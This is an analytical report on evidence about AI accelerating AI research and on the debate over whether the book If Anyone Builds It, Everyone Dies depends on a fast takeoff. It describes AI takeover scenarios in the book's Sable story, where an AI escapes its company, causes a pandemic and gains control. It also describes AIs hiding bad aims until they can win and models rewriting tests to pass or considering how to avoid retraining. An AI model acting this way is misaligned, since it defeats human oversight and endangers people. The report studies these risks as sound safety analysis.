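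The limits of software are just as uncertain. Forethought sees no good reason to think that they lie only slightly above human ability. Companies will probably train the first automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that software could become much more efficient. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), partly by asking experts to guess how far efficiency could exceed the brain's. In a comment under the paper, one of the two agrees that the uncertainty is "way bigger" than their simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

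Ord writes that an intelligence explosion could reach the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data long before it reached the limits of intelligence. An AI that stopped improving at one of these points might still be superintelligent, or it might be an excellent researcher in some fields and no better than a person in others.

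## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

In 2026, AI did far more of the work of AI research than in any earlier year, and by several measures it also improved faster. The books' account of self-improvement predicts both. But companies were also buying more chips, with help from fast-growing revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

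### What would count as evidence

A company may make faster progress for a while by doubling its chips or finding a better training method. Either case supports the books' mechanism only if the resulting AI speeds up research, and the AI produced by that research speeds it up again.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts this condition into a single number, modeled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

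R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The term χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains in the next model after testing, review and training, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

If a gain could make research 30 percent more productive, but two-thirds of the benefit gets through and further progress becomes 25 percent harder, R is 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. If the company improves its testing so that nine-tenths of the benefit gets through, R rises to 1.08 and the loop sustains itself, even though the AI is no more intelligent.

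The formula for R doesn't include the speed of research. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the staff and chips produces gains twice as fast but also uses up the easier improvements twice as fast. He concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a self-sustaining loop. A rich company can progress quickly with R below 1, and a loop with R above 1 can be too slow to notice, because a small gain grows at most R-fold per development cycle. If R is 1.1 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain takes more than three and a half years to double.

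The loop might also run through several companies at once, which a study of one company could miss. If two companies each had an R of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would have an R of 1.1.

Burtsev's results are theoretical, and he doesn't estimate R for any real laboratory. To estimate it, researchers would have to track the gains through several generations of models, which is much harder than plotting benchmark scores.

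### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

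Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

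In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests instead that people did most of the research behind the bend in the curve at an ordinary pace and the results arrived together. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would also have had spare computing power by then for several larger training runs in quick succession.

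By a rough calculation, delayed results could account for much of the sevenfold figure, though not obviously for all of it. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, and the two years before that had lowered it by about 0.044. Spread evenly over the whole period, the fall is just under 0.06 a year, or less than three times the old rate. The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should soon flatten. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as that year.

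Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which also falls over time, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice solving problems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

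In 2026 the mismatch goes the other way. The loss broke its trend, but two indexes that combine many capability tests did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, which the loss wouldn't capture. Until someone tests this, the sevenfold figure should be read only as a measure of text prediction at one company, not as a sevenfold acceleration in AI.

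### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has also studied the question inside Anthropic, which gave METR's staff unusual access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team worked for eleven weeks, examining test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees.

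METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes other companies' models, the figure falls to 1.4.

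METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would have added about 0.7, making progress about 1.7 times as fast on its own.

The 80 percent figure is a judgment that outsiders can't check. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

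One of the best objections uses public data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started training "reasoning" models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still being updated in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up similarly, but only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company appears to have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

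This fits the timing well, and METR itself says other causes played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and the redacted evidence would matter most for that question. Another skeptical reading, in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), undercuts less of METR's result. It redraws the graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and the slope afterward is still 1.63 times as steep as before.

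Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace isn't yet an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten years' worth of progress would still take five years. The graph has one slope before the change and one after it. To show compounding, it would need a third, even steeper slope from a period when extra chips and staff couldn't explain the increase.

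### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies publish much more about how they use AI in research than about how much faster the research goes. The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

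Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Coding is also only part of the job. If engineers spent half their time writing code and now write it eight times as fast, they get through their work as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's tests of research ability are more informative, because they compare AI with people:

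- **Speeding up a training program.** Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold.
- **Open-ended research.** Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.
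- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude judged whether a model's suggestion was better than what the person did. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The sample favors the AI, since it contains only moments when the person chose badly, so the improvement over time means more than the 64 percent.

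AI therefore does best when people have already set the goal and a computer can score the result. The optimization test is close to an ideal case, so it is not evidence that AI would speed up research 52-fold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. Until June, AI agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

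Agent-workdays measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea counts as much as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown a lot over the same period. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

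The companies' estimates of their overall speed are weaker evidence. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, and Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

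### Trials of programmers' speed

METR had reason to distrust such estimates because of a randomized trial it ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers working on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

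That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested tools from before AI agents could work alone for hours and its participants knew their own code unusually well. It is still useful as evidence that programmers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. A reported fourfold gain could therefore easily be a twofold one.

METR (2026) had newer data on programmers by February 2026, but the experiment had become harder to run because many programmers no longer wanted to do a random half of their work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most, so a trial of those who remained would tend to underestimate its benefit. In a later METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That is well below Anthropic's figure, but both figures rely on self-reports.

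So the best controlled evidence is out of date, and most of the recent evidence is uncontrolled. Testing the models themselves is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving so quickly that they are becoming harder to measure.

Even a perfect trial of programmers would measure only how fast they complete the tasks they already have. The feedback loop depends on how much better the next model becomes as a result. Faster programmers may spend the time they save on experiments that have to wait for chips, or on tools the company didn't need.

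### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

Before most of these measurements existed, the information-systems scholar Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the books had no evidence behind them. He examined *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the forecast *AI 2027*, and said that the record contains "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion that Good described. He claimed that progress was not accelerating, that it was becoming more expensive, that people were behind every major breakthrough, and that no AI had kept improving itself without them.

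The first claim was already doubtful when he made it. He supports it with a graph on which an "observed" line for loss falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025. But he calculated that line from the growth in training compute, using a scaling law from 2020, rather than plotting measured losses. It would be smooth whatever had happened to the real models, so it can't show that no break occurred. By contrast, Epoch AI used measured scores and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, in addition to the faster rise in its index from April 2024. The 2026 data from OpenAI and Anthropic add to this evidence.

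El Louadi's evidence on cost has a similar weakness. He compares annual spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100, so gains of 16 points a year couldn't have lasted long, however capable the models became. Research may well be getting more expensive, as the history of computer chips suggests, but slowing gains on an exam that models have nearly mastered aren't evidence of it.

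El Louadi's other claims have held up better. The acceleration of 2024 seems to have come from reasoning models, which human researchers developed, so it supports the view that progress can speed up but not Good's reason for it. In 2026, AI agents designed experiments and made research code many times faster, which weakens the claim that people do all the important work. But people still chose the problems and decided which results to pursue. El Louadi was wrong about the pace of progress, but he was right that nobody had shown an AI improving itself generation after generation without human direction. The laboratories agree with him on that, and Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" on full self-improvement.

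The sixty years in his heading are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument concerns what happens once machines can do the work of AI researchers, and for nearly all of that time they could do none of it. Defenders of the books would lose this reply if AI came to do most of the research and progress still only kept pace with the supply of chips. That would be real evidence against an explosion.

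### What is missing for r and for a loop without people

None of this shows whether r, the returns to software research, is above the threshold of 1. Estimating r requires good figures for the growth of both software efficiency and research effort, and researchers had neither in 2026.

Calculating the first figure from OpenAI's loss record requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, because a lower loss may come from better algorithms, a larger training run or better data. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models since 2024.

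Research effort is harder to measure now that it includes work by AI agents, and laboratories publish almost nothing about how much they spend on that work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the share. The estimate of r depends heavily on how fast effort is growing. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, r is about 2.1. But if agents have raised the growth in effort to tenfold too, r is only 1. So a large increase in AI labor could speed up progress even if returns are too low to sustain the acceleration.

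All the data also come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, so they can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, but AI agents could provide the extra labor more cheaply. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

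Every measurement so far is of people and AI working together, so none shows how fast AI would do research alone. Taking people out might speed research up a great deal, since Favaro and Clark expect human review to become the bottleneck once AI writes code faster than anyone can read it. It might also slow research down, if unsupervised agents used their computing power on bad ideas that a person would have stopped. The doubled pace at Anthropic is consistent with either outcome, because its researchers were still choosing what to work on.

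## Whether the argument of If Anyone Builds It needs a sudden jump

The measurements from 2026 show faster progress but no leap to superintelligence, and the models of self-improvement fit a takeoff of months or years better than one of days. These findings would count heavily against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if its warning depended on a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't, but several readers who share much of their fear of AI think it does. The two sides argued about this in reviews, replies and long comment threads in the second half of 2025.

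### The steps of the argument

The book's case goes roughly as follows. Steps three to five follow a summary by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which Max Harms of MIRI quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025).

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nothing makes it impossible.
2. They grow AIs through training instead of designing them, so they can neither choose nor check what an AI ends up wanting.
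3. A superintelligence wouldn't come to value people just because it was intelligent.
4. Power and resources help with almost any aim, and people compete for resources and might switch the AI off. It would get rid of them as a side effect of pursuing its aim.
5. People get only one real attempt at giving a superintelligence the right aims, because a failure kills them.
6. So if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone dies, and governments should stop anyone from trying.

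According to Harms, none of the first four steps depends on speed. An AI's aims could be alien to its makers whether it became superintelligent in a weekend or over twenty years. The dispute is about the fifth step and how much it adds to the sixth.

Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has the same title as the book, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares describing the main difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its aims, and after it, the AI is strong enough to do both. When a test flight fails, the pilot may die but other people can learn from the crash and try again. Nobody would be left to learn from a failed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't go and repair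 once it has left.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong question from 2025, quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. The first is that people have to succeed the first time they build an AI able to defeat them. The second is that they can't learn how to succeed from experiments and failures with weaker AIs. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Similarly, a parachutist's first jump has to go right, but training on the ground makes that much more likely.

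### The Sable story

The second part of the book is a story about how AI might cause human extinction. A company called Galvanic has a new model, Sable, which becomes more capable when it uses more chips. One evening the engineers give it some hard mathematics problems and all their chips, and leave it running for sixteen hours. During the night Sable concludes that it would do better with more skills and resources, and unlike earlier models it comes up with a plan that works.

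Copies of Sable soon run outside the company's control. They collect money, computing power and human helpers, and hold back rival AI projects. Sable then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatments, so they give it more chips and let AI run more of the economy. Within months it effectively controls the world. It makes itself superintelligent only later, and people die because it kills them or because its factories make the planet uninhabitable.

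In this report's terms, the takeover in the book's story comes before the takeoff. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. His colleague Rob Bensinger describes the story as a soft takeoff in which AI stalls at about human level. Bensinger says Yudkowsky and Soares based the overnight run on the behavior of OpenAI's o3, which had recently made a big advance on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI.

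Bensinger argues that the field regularly advances by steps as large as Sable's overnight advance, and that these steps still form fairly smooth curves when viewed in a certain way. An advance like Sable's could therefore be part of a gradual takeoff.

### Collier's objection

Of the book's critics, Clara Collier pressed hardest on speed, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*. She worries about superintelligence too, and thinks capable AIs with their own plans would have a real chance of taking over the world. But she found that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it, although its main conclusions rely on it. By fast takeoff she means a rapid and sharp rise from below human ability to above it on most or all mental tasks, so her term includes a sudden jump as well as a short duration.

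Collier objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They conclude that people will almost certainly fail, because people hardly ever solve a difficult technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier replies that this follows only if mistakes made with earlier AIs teach people nothing about superintelligence, which would require superintelligence to be radically different from everything before it. She thinks people will have more than one shot if AI improves continuously, even quite fast.

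She also traces the book's policy proposal to the same assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. She thinks such a low limit makes sense only if the danger comes from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly matters.

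Her last piece of evidence is Yudkowsky's position in 2006. He expected programmers to write AIs by hand and, as Collier tells it, argued that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. Developers now grow their AIs, and he has reached the same conclusion. If the sudden change is the real reason for that conclusion, it doesn't depend on how today's AIs are made, and the chapter on that subject adds little to the argument. Harms remembers the old argument differently. He says the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would find them, which would be just as true in a slow takeoff.

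### A difference of degree

Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms defends this with the example of an asteroid that astronomers have only just spotted. Space agencies have rockets and already know a lot that would help them deflect it, but they would still get only one try, because a miss would be deadly everywhere and irreversible. Harms says that Yudkowsky considers today's research on controlling AI insufficient but not irrelevant.

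The asteroid example shows that people can have relevant experience and still get only one try, but not that the try would fail. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid on its first attempt, using what it had learned from decades of other missions.

Commenters under Harms's post defended the Sable story itself. One wrote that Sable doesn't have a new kind of ability. Earlier models already looked for ways around obstacles, for example by rewriting tests so their code would pass, and Sable does the same with much more computing power. Another pointed out that the book mentions models from 2024 that had thought about how to avoid retraining. This commenter compared the three technical advances behind Sable with the ones that produced OpenAI's o1, and put the story at about the 80th percentile of weirdness given current trends. The story is more abrupt than the commenter expects,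 but its technology has precedents.

Clara Collier joined the discussion and agreed that "foom" was inaccurate. She had written several drafts that distinguished between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity, but then chose the most extreme wording. She still maintained that the story makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between the AI that takes over and the ones before it.

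Collier has a good answer to the argument that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree. If that is true, what developers learned from containing those models should help them contain Sable. In the book it doesn't help, because the safeguards are "clever tricks" while Sable's abilities are "deep". Collier objects that this choice of adjectives is not evidence of how real safeguards would perform.

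The commenter replied that AI has repeatedly surprised developers trying to control it, so they should expect it to surprise them when it matters most. Collier thought this argument was better than the book's, but pointed out that developers have also fixed many of the problems, such as the hostile behavior of Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney. This mixed record is a reason to expect more failures, but it isn't enough to conclude that the decisive attempt will fail.

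She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She thought there was a wide range of capability in which AIs would be better than human experts but still unable to defeat everyone, partly because she doubted they could do the necessary biology without slow experiments. What happened in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

By the end of their exchange, Collier and Harms were closer than their essays suggest. Collier said the case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but she couldn't see how it could be certain. She wrote that she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high, but that this one sets out to prove much more. Harms accepted that the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die. He had never read it as a conclusive proof, and hoped it would persuade people that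 superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

One commenter went further than Collier and denied that there would be any decisive system to get right. The commenter compared AI to genetic engineering, which people might use to make each generation a little more capable until the enhanced people were better than everyone else at everything. They would gradually take over more jobs, wealth and offices, with no clear moment when "the superhuman" arrived. AI might take over in the same way, with people correcting each version's faults in the next. This is an alternative to the book's picture, but it isn't obviously safe. Humans would still become obsolete, and they might notice too late that they could no longer correct anything.

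### The premise Shlegeris finds missing

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recommends the book to general readers and considers its first two parts the best explanation of the risk available to them. But he thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two claims. He has a lot of sympathy for the careful one, which is that if anyone built a superintelligence with today's methods, in a world like today's, everyone would die. The other is the claim in the title, which leaves out those conditions.

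Shlegeris sees two ways to get from the careful claim to the title, each of which needs an extra premise. The authors could argue that the world will still look much as it does today when superintelligence arrives, either because it arrives very soon or because weaker AI changes little. Or they could accept that the world may be very different by then and argue that the differences won't save anyone.

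A sudden jump would make the first premise true, because the world would have no time to change if AI went from its present level to superintelligence over a weekend. Shlegeris believed this was the argument when he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. He now thinks they rely on the second premise, since they don't commit to dates or claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. The book contains almost no defense of that premise, and Shlegeris rejects it. A December 2025 review on Lawfare also lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

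Shlegeris had made the same complaint about *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's short statement of its case. He argued in the comments that if AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before superintelligence, everybody will be able to see that AI is a very big deal. Researchers could put those AIs to work on safety, study how dangerous aims arise, and use AIs they can control for tasks they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. The human-level AIs would be risky too, but people would have a better chance of controlling them.

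A contributor to *The Problem* asked whether a three-year window of this kind would change the conclusion. One critic answered that it would make the analysis much more complicated, and that a takeover would then seem about a third as likely. That estimate is a guess, but it shows how much can depend on a period the book barely describes.

Shlegeris compared leaving the period out to warning that America will be invaded on the east coast when you think either coast is possible. Even if an invasion would be equally bad on either coast, people can't judge the warning properly. The contributor replied that the intended readers didn't know any geography and the difference wasn't worth the space in a short introduction. This defense is fair for a short essay, but weaker for a book whose title states a near certainty.

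### Yudkowsky's dragon

Yudkowsky argued in the comments on *The Problem* that the book's argument doesn't need a sudden jump. He gave the example of a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. The keepers can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but they learn all of it while their mistakes can't kill them. At some point they have to trust that what they learned also holds for the adult. They face this problem whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and whether the city has one dragon or a hundred with different owners.

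Shlegeris agreed that the keepers can't remove all the risk, but not that the example shows the risk is high. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if you have never tested it there. Only some differences between the test and the real thing matter, so Yudkowsky has to say which ones would make an AI's good behavior break down.

Shlegeris thinks much depends on how capable AIs are when they start to want to take over, and how capable they must be to do it. If they could take over long before they wanted to, people would have very capable AIs that weren't plotting against them and could help with the next generation. If they wanted to take over long before they could, researchers would have time to study the problem and test remedies while failure was still survivable. The dangerous case is when both happen at about the same level of ability.

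Speed matters here because it determines how much time separates the two levels. Suppose AIs that want a takeover must become ten times as capable, on some measure, before they can carry one out. If their ability triples every year, that takes just over two years. If it doubles every week, it takes a little more than three weeks, which is hardly enough time to find out what is wrong.

Yudkowsky replied by supposing that two dozen things change between the period when people can observe failures and the period when failures kill them. In his example, the developers see early signs of twelve changes, cleverly foresee another six, and miss the other six. He doubts that even two-thirds of the solutions they worked out in the safe period would hold up the first time they were really needed, and two-thirds wouldn't be enough.

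People can disagree so strongly about a gradual takeoff because small differences in the odds they give each change lead to large differences in the overall odds. If all 24 changes had to go well, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of doing so, people would get through about 79 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, that falls to 48 percent, and at 90 percent to only 8 percent. But the changes are probably not independent. If developers understood well why their AIs behave as they do, it would help with nearly all of the changes, and if they didn't, they would probably fail at many.

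*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about this problem between an optimist and a pessimist, makes much the same point. The pessimist says the danger is equally fatal whether AI takes a day or a decade to become stronger than people. The optimist accepts that the danger is real but asks why anyone is so sure it is large, since today's AI works only because it generalizes well from its training to new cases.

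So the dragon example supports Christiano's first claim, that there is a decisive attempt, but it doesn't establish the second. Yudkowsky's reasons for the second claim concern what changes in an AI when it becomes able to win, and he would have to defend each reason separately.

### MacAskill's chain and Bensinger's general

MacAskill makes a similar complaint in his review, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. He thinks sudden, sharp leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, although AI might still go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He writes that the first part of the book moves from current models to strong superintelligence and skips the period in between. He considers that period crucial because people would then have enormous amounts of AI labor to help them, and would see much better what the first superintelligences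 will be like.

MacAskill therefore divides the problem into steps. People first have to control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help control one at human level, then use both to help with the next, and so on. That way, they never have to control a strong superintelligence by themselves. Each step is easier than going straight to superintelligence, but an early failure could carry over into later steps, because a badly aligned AI would be helping to check its successor.

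Bensinger, who speaks for himself but draws on his colleagues at MIRI, thinks the AI helpers would be of little use. They might be as stumped as the people, mislead them by mistake, produce nothing useful, or realize that helping wasn't in their interest. He suspects that an AI smart enough to solve the problem would also be smart enough to notice that its aims differ from people's. Shlegeris disagrees with him most directly on this point, because he thinks an AI might well be good enough to help long before it started plotting. Neither can point to an experiment with AIs of that level.

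Bensinger also gave several reasons why a gradual takeoff wouldn't reassure him. He argued that trends usually hold for a few years before new ones replace them, so a smooth path to superintelligence would take a lot of luck. Even Christiano had given a sudden takeoff a chance of about 30 percent. In 2022 he said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI progress in mathematics might raise that to 50 percent, and he later lost the bet. The result is better evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics than about whether it would do so in one jump, since models took several years to pass through the human range.

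A smooth rise in ability can also produce a sudden change in power. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army eventually becomes big enough anyway, and the general's loyalty when a coup would fail is little evidence of what the general will do when it would succeed. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the book's online supplement, makes a related point about partial success with the example of primates, which didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to being human.

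The general is a better example than the dragon because he has a reason to wait, which explains why good behavior might stop. But a slow buildup also gives the ruler time to overhear a plot, appoint a second general or stop sending soldiers. Bensinger is pessimistic about whether rulers would use that time. He expects AI companies to keep patching each problem with little effort and moving on, as he thinks they have done so far.

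MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him on several points. He doesn't want a race to superintelligence, he supports government monitoring of computing power, and he thinks the option of slowing AI down later will be extremely valuable. He puts the probability of a takeover somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, which he considers far too high. But if the claim is only that today's work is insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so confident that it will still be insufficient after years of help from AIs at about human level? Bensinger's examples show that failure is possible and give reasons to fear it, but they don't show that it is nearly certain.

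### How Sable compares with AI 2027

Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, liked the book but not the Sable story. He called Sable's new way of using chips a deus ex machina, because it turns a world where many AIs gradually improve into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended the technique if they think it is likely, since that is where they disagree with nearly everyone else, and that they had no reason to include it otherwise. He doubted that anything like the technique existed yet, but after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story, Google DeepMind released Deep Think, a system that pursues many lines of reasoning at once.

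Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares really imagine an AI that goes "from zero to scary" too fast for anyone to notice. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky did say he mainly expected a very sudden end. But an author can expect a jump even if his argument doesn't depend on one, and Harms and Bensinger are right to separate the two claims. Shlegeris and Alexander can still complain that the book shows only the kind of future Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and leaves readers to work out what would happen in the others.

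Alexander compares the story with *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write with a team led by forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, an AI's aims go wrong gradually while its developer is testing it. The company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy step by step because that is profitable. They have several chances to notice the danger and intervene, and in one of the two endings they slow down in time. Collier prefers this scenario because the people in it fail for plausible human reasons and could have done better.

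Yet *AI 2027* has the faster takeoff of the two. Its AIs automate AI research and become superintelligent within a year of surpassing the best programmers, while Sable takes over the world without any intelligence explosion. Harms uses this to argue that critics are wrong to treat continuous progress as the opposite of an explosion, and he is right. But Sable surprises its makers overnight, whereas the AIs in *AI 2027* improve very quickly while their makers can watch. Collier's objection depends on whether people can learn from each AI before the next one arrives, and a year of rapid but visible progress would give them some chance to learn.

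In late 2025, *AI 2027* pushed its estimates of when AI would automate programming back by a few years. That revision concerned the timeline, which is separate from how long the takeoff would last.

### The argument with and without a jump

Suppose that AI starts out about as capable as a good human professional at work done on a computer, and ends up a thousand times as capable on some suitable measure. This could happen in a single training run, or over three years with developers finishing a new model every three months. In the slower case, each of the twelve models would be about 1.8 times as capable as the last.

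| Conclusion | With a jump | With a three-year rise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't reliably choose an AI's aims with present methods | Unaffected by speed | True at the start, but methods may improve |
| There is a first AI that could defeat everyone | Holds | Holds, unless control passes to many AIs with no decisive moment |
| Earlier AIs teach people too little to succeed | Very plausible | Needs a separate argument |
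| Everyone almost certainly dies | Follows if the AI's aims are bad and it can win | Not established |
| Governments should stop the work now | Strong case, because waiting brings no useful evidence | Depends on the size of the risk and on whether people could stop later |

Even with a sudden jump, the book's conclusion would follow only if the new AI had aims that led it to harm people and turned its intelligence into power over a world that people still controlled. But people would have no experience with anything like it, so Collier's main objection would largely disappear.

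In the three-year case, the last AI that couldn't take over is nearly as capable as the first one that could, which means much less changes between the two than in a sudden jump. The remaining worry, which Bensinger illustrates with a general, is that an AI with bad aims might behave well until it could win. Three years of good behavior could therefore mean that AIs have good aims or that they are hiding bad ones, and how well people could tell the difference depends on how well AIs hide their aims.

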